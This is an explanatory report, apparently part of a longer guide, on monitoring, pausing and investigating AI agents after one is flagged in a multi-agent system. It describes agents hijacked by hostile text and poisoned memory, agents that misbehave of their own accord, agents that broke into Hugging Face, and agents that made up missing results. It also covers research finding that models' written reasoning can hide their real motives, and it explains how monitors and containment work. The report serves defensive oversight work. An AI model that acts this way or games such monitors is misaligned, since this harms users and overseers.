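Every later check on a counterparty depends on its logs having been kept, though keeping them longer reveals nothing by itself. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says that when customers have asked the company to retain no data, OpenAI cannot explain in detail what its monitor found, and the stopped chat cannot resume. But long records hold users' private material, and ASD warns that agents' logs are large and repetitive, which makes the useful parts hard to find. ASD also recommends running agents where they cannot write to the logs, so that a misbehaving agent cannot edit the evidence.

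Rereading doesn't interrupt the agent's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's training and test runs takes about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. At that ratio, $0.50 would pay for checking an agent whose own computing costs $2.50. OpenAI keeps the cost down by using simple detectors that continuously read the model's internal activity and send only suspicious cases to more expensive investigators. The company believes, with hindsight, that its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But rereading can mislead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including Anthropic's, that found a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives.

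Replaying a decision many times, with and without the suspect message, shows whether the message affected the outcome. If misbehaviour falls from 50% to 10%, about 20 runs of each kind will usually show it. Detecting a fall from 98% to 93% takes more than 250 of each. Effects that small are likely when several messages support the same bad decision, as they often did in Chidichimo's experiments. The replays must run in a sealed environment, or each one could send the payment again.

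A hold lets the agent keep working while reviewers see what it is trying to do. If one of the twenty readers tries to send bank details to the same outside address, a reviewer learns far more from that attempt than from a week of clean logs, and no money is lost. But the hold also delays legitimate payments, and the people who approve them may stop reading carefully. The hold fails if the agent's software checks permissions only when the agent starts, so the operator has to make sure the software checks them again before every sensitive action. ASD describes a customer-support agent that keeps using an old authorisation after an attacker has compromised one of its components.

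The ASD (2026) notice about the Australian gym shows why a hold can be worth the delay. The assistant removed a customer from the waiting list and could not put that customer back.

Clearing a counterparty's memory removes notes that might affect it later, but also destroys evidence and useful work, so the operator should copy the memory first. OpenAI preserved the stored data when it took its compromised package store offline on July 5. Deleting only the suspect notes keeps more of the agent's work than restoring an old copy, but a reviewer may miss a reworded note or one saved in an ordinary file.

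Pausing an agent gives investigators time, but it reveals nothing about the agent and does not undo what the agent has already done. When OpenAI's monitor stops a customer's agent, OpenAI tells the customer to send no further actions, not to retry automatically, and to have someone compare the finished work with the original task. The company also warns that a message confirming a block does not prove the agent has stopped. A pause can also harm other agents' work. In one of ASD's scenarios, parts of a system fail, some agents make up the missing results, and others accept them as true. If the scheduling agent needs a price from the paused purchasing agent, the operator should make sure the scheduling agent receives a clear notice that the price is unavailable.

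### Matching the response to the flag and the link

How much to check an agent depends on costs and probabilities, and the reason for the flag shows what to check. In the table, "mere contact" means that the records show an exchange but the counterparty used nothing from it.

| Link to the flagged agent | Hijacked by someone's text | Misbehaved of its own accord | Cause unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
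| Received and used its text | Search memory for the hostile text and hold risky actions, because the agent may be following it | Reread what the agent did next, because the text may have persuaded it | Reread now, and hold actions that nobody could undo |
| Shares its memory | Copy the memory, then remove the hostile text, which may take effect much later | Review the flagged agent's notes, because any of them may carry its goal | Make the memory read-only, which is easy to reverse |
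| Same model | Test a copy on the hostile text, because it may have the same weakness | Test copies in similar situations, because they may have the same fault | Review the flag first, because the group may include thousands of agents |
| Same task | Check whether the agent opened the same page or tool | Check whether the task is possible, and withdraw it if not | Check the task once on behalf of every agent that has it |
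| Mere contact | No extra check, because the agent used nothing that could carry the text | No extra check, because the agent used nothing that could influence it | No extra check unless the review finds another link |

An agent can have several of these links at once. One of the twenty readers might run on the same model as the purchasing agent and also have saved that agent's price note. If the purchasing agent was hijacked, the operator should search that reader's memory. If the purchasing agent misbehaved on its own, the operator should also test how the shared model behaves under similar pressure.

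The table covers agents that the flagged one might have influenced. If text hijacked the purchasing agent, the operator also needs to find out who sent that text. The sender might be an agent that never received anything from the purchasing agent, so the operator would miss it by tracing only the purchasing agent's outgoing messages.

American agencies draw a similar line between hijacking and other causes. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the US government's new official term for AI. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. Actions that result from hostile text, or from a fault someone deliberately built into the model, count as instructed.

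That distinction helps establish who is responsible, but it is less useful for tracing other suspects. A fault in a model's weights affects every copy, whether it was deliberate or accidental, so the operator should look for agents on the same model in either case. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as a case in which no incident happened but there was a foreseeable risk of one. This seems to fit an agent that read and saved a bad goal from a misaligned agent but never acted on it. If the operator counted only the agents that went on to do harm, it would underestimate the transmission probability, so recording near-misses would improve the estimate.

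### When extra scrutiny ends

Extra scrutiny accumulates quickly if it never ends. In the invented company, about 24% of agents have a flagged direct counterparty. If a new set of flags fell at random each week, two-thirds of the agents would be under suspicion after four weeks, even if the number of misbehaving agents had not changed.

The operator can prevent this by recording the reason for each measure. Suppose it holds the scheduling agent's bookings only because of the purchasing agent's flag, and rereads the reporting agent's work only because it suspects the scheduling agent. If a reviewer finds that the outside address belonged to the company's new accountants, the flag was wrong and both measures should end. The two agents are then no riskier than they would have been without the flag, and the operator would be keeping the measures on evidence it knows is false.

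A reader that tried to send bank details to a stranger should stay under review even after the purchasing agent is cleared, because there is other evidence against it. But if the only other evidence against an agent is a flag from a looser threshold that the operator used because of the original contact, a reviewer should judge the behaviour again at the ordinary threshold.

When the original flag was right, clean checks can gradually restore trust. One clean, independent reread lowers the risk for a counterparty that already passed from 2.3% to about 0.5%, and a second lowers it to 0.1%, the level of an agent with no known link. Reading the same log twice with the same model doesn't count as two independent checks.

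Time without misbehavior is weak evidence that an agent is uncorrupted, because a stored instruction may take effect only during certain tasks. A reader that approves one payment a month has almost no chance to misuse its payment rights in a week. Counting the tasks in which the instruction could take effect is therefore better than counting days. If it took effect in one in five such tasks, independently each time, a corrupted agent would have an 11% chance of completing ten without misbehaving and a 1% chance of completing twenty.

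A time limit is still useful because it makes someone decide whether a restriction should continue. ASD recommends expiry timers for the authority that agents delegate to one another, and an operator could put the same kind of timer on extra scrutiny. For a counterparty with a 0.7% risk, a burdensome restriction should lapse unless someone renews it for a stated reason. A restriction on the flagged agent itself should stay in place until someone lifts it. OpenAI advises users to leave a stopped task stopped if they cannot tell whether it is safe. Users who decide that the agent acted properly can sometimes let it continue, but the monitor stays on and may stop it again.

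OpenAI used a stricter process after the Hugging Face attack. It paused use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then reviewed each type of work separately. Some work resumed under new controls, and some needed further changes first. The company prioritized safety research. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise recommend that developers verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.

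### Current operating rules and guidance

After its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the agents' activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes of being notified that the alert is false. These alerts, which cover events such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity.

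The decision rule supports this approach when the possible harm is large. If an alert has a 29% chance of being right and a pause would prevent 90% of the harm, pausing is worthwhile whenever the possible harm is more than about four times the harm from pausing. A break-in at another company could easily do far more than four times as much harm as a delayed test.

The rule would be too slow for the fastest-spreading fault considered earlier, which doubled the number of faulty agents about every seven minutes. In the hour allowed for notification and review, one faulty agent could become about 400. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if staff don't respond to a page within a short time. Automatically holding the flagged agent's outgoing messages until staff decide would limit the spread.

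OpenAI plans tools that can halt tests by type of work, agent or task. These suit problems with a common cause, such as a faulty model or an impossible task. They are less suited to problems that spread from agent to agent, because agents on different models and tasks can read the same message board. For those, an operator would need another tool that could select every agent that had opened a particular file or used a particular channel.

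The practices published by NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary and mainly meant for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say that companies deploying such agents may also find them useful. The agencies recommend limiting agents to approved communication channels, using computing environments only once where possible, and finding places where agents could leave material for later ones. They also recommend deciding in advance how to respond to particular scenarios and building systems that enforce those responses automatically. A company could include its thresholds in these plans, so that staff wouldn't have to argue during an attack about whether a pause is worth the disruption.

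OWASP (2025) lists poisoned memory, forged messages between agents and cascading failures among the ten main risks of agent systems. According to SC Media, the signs of a cascade that OWASP describes include rapid spread, spread between customers' systems, and feedback loops of repeated unsafe actions. Signs like these would justify moving from checks on individual agents to closing a shared channel. When looking for them, the operator should count confirmed unsafe actions, not flags.

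ASD recommends that several agents approve moderately risky actions, and that a person also approve the riskiest ones. Agents that share a model or have read the same hostile text could all approve the same bad payment, so the approvers should have neither link to the suspected agent.

NIST is still developing more detailed American guidance. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to adapt the government's standard security controls to AI, including multi-agent systems. As of the project page's October 20, 2026 update, NIST had published a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but the controls for multi-agent systems were still a proposed use case.
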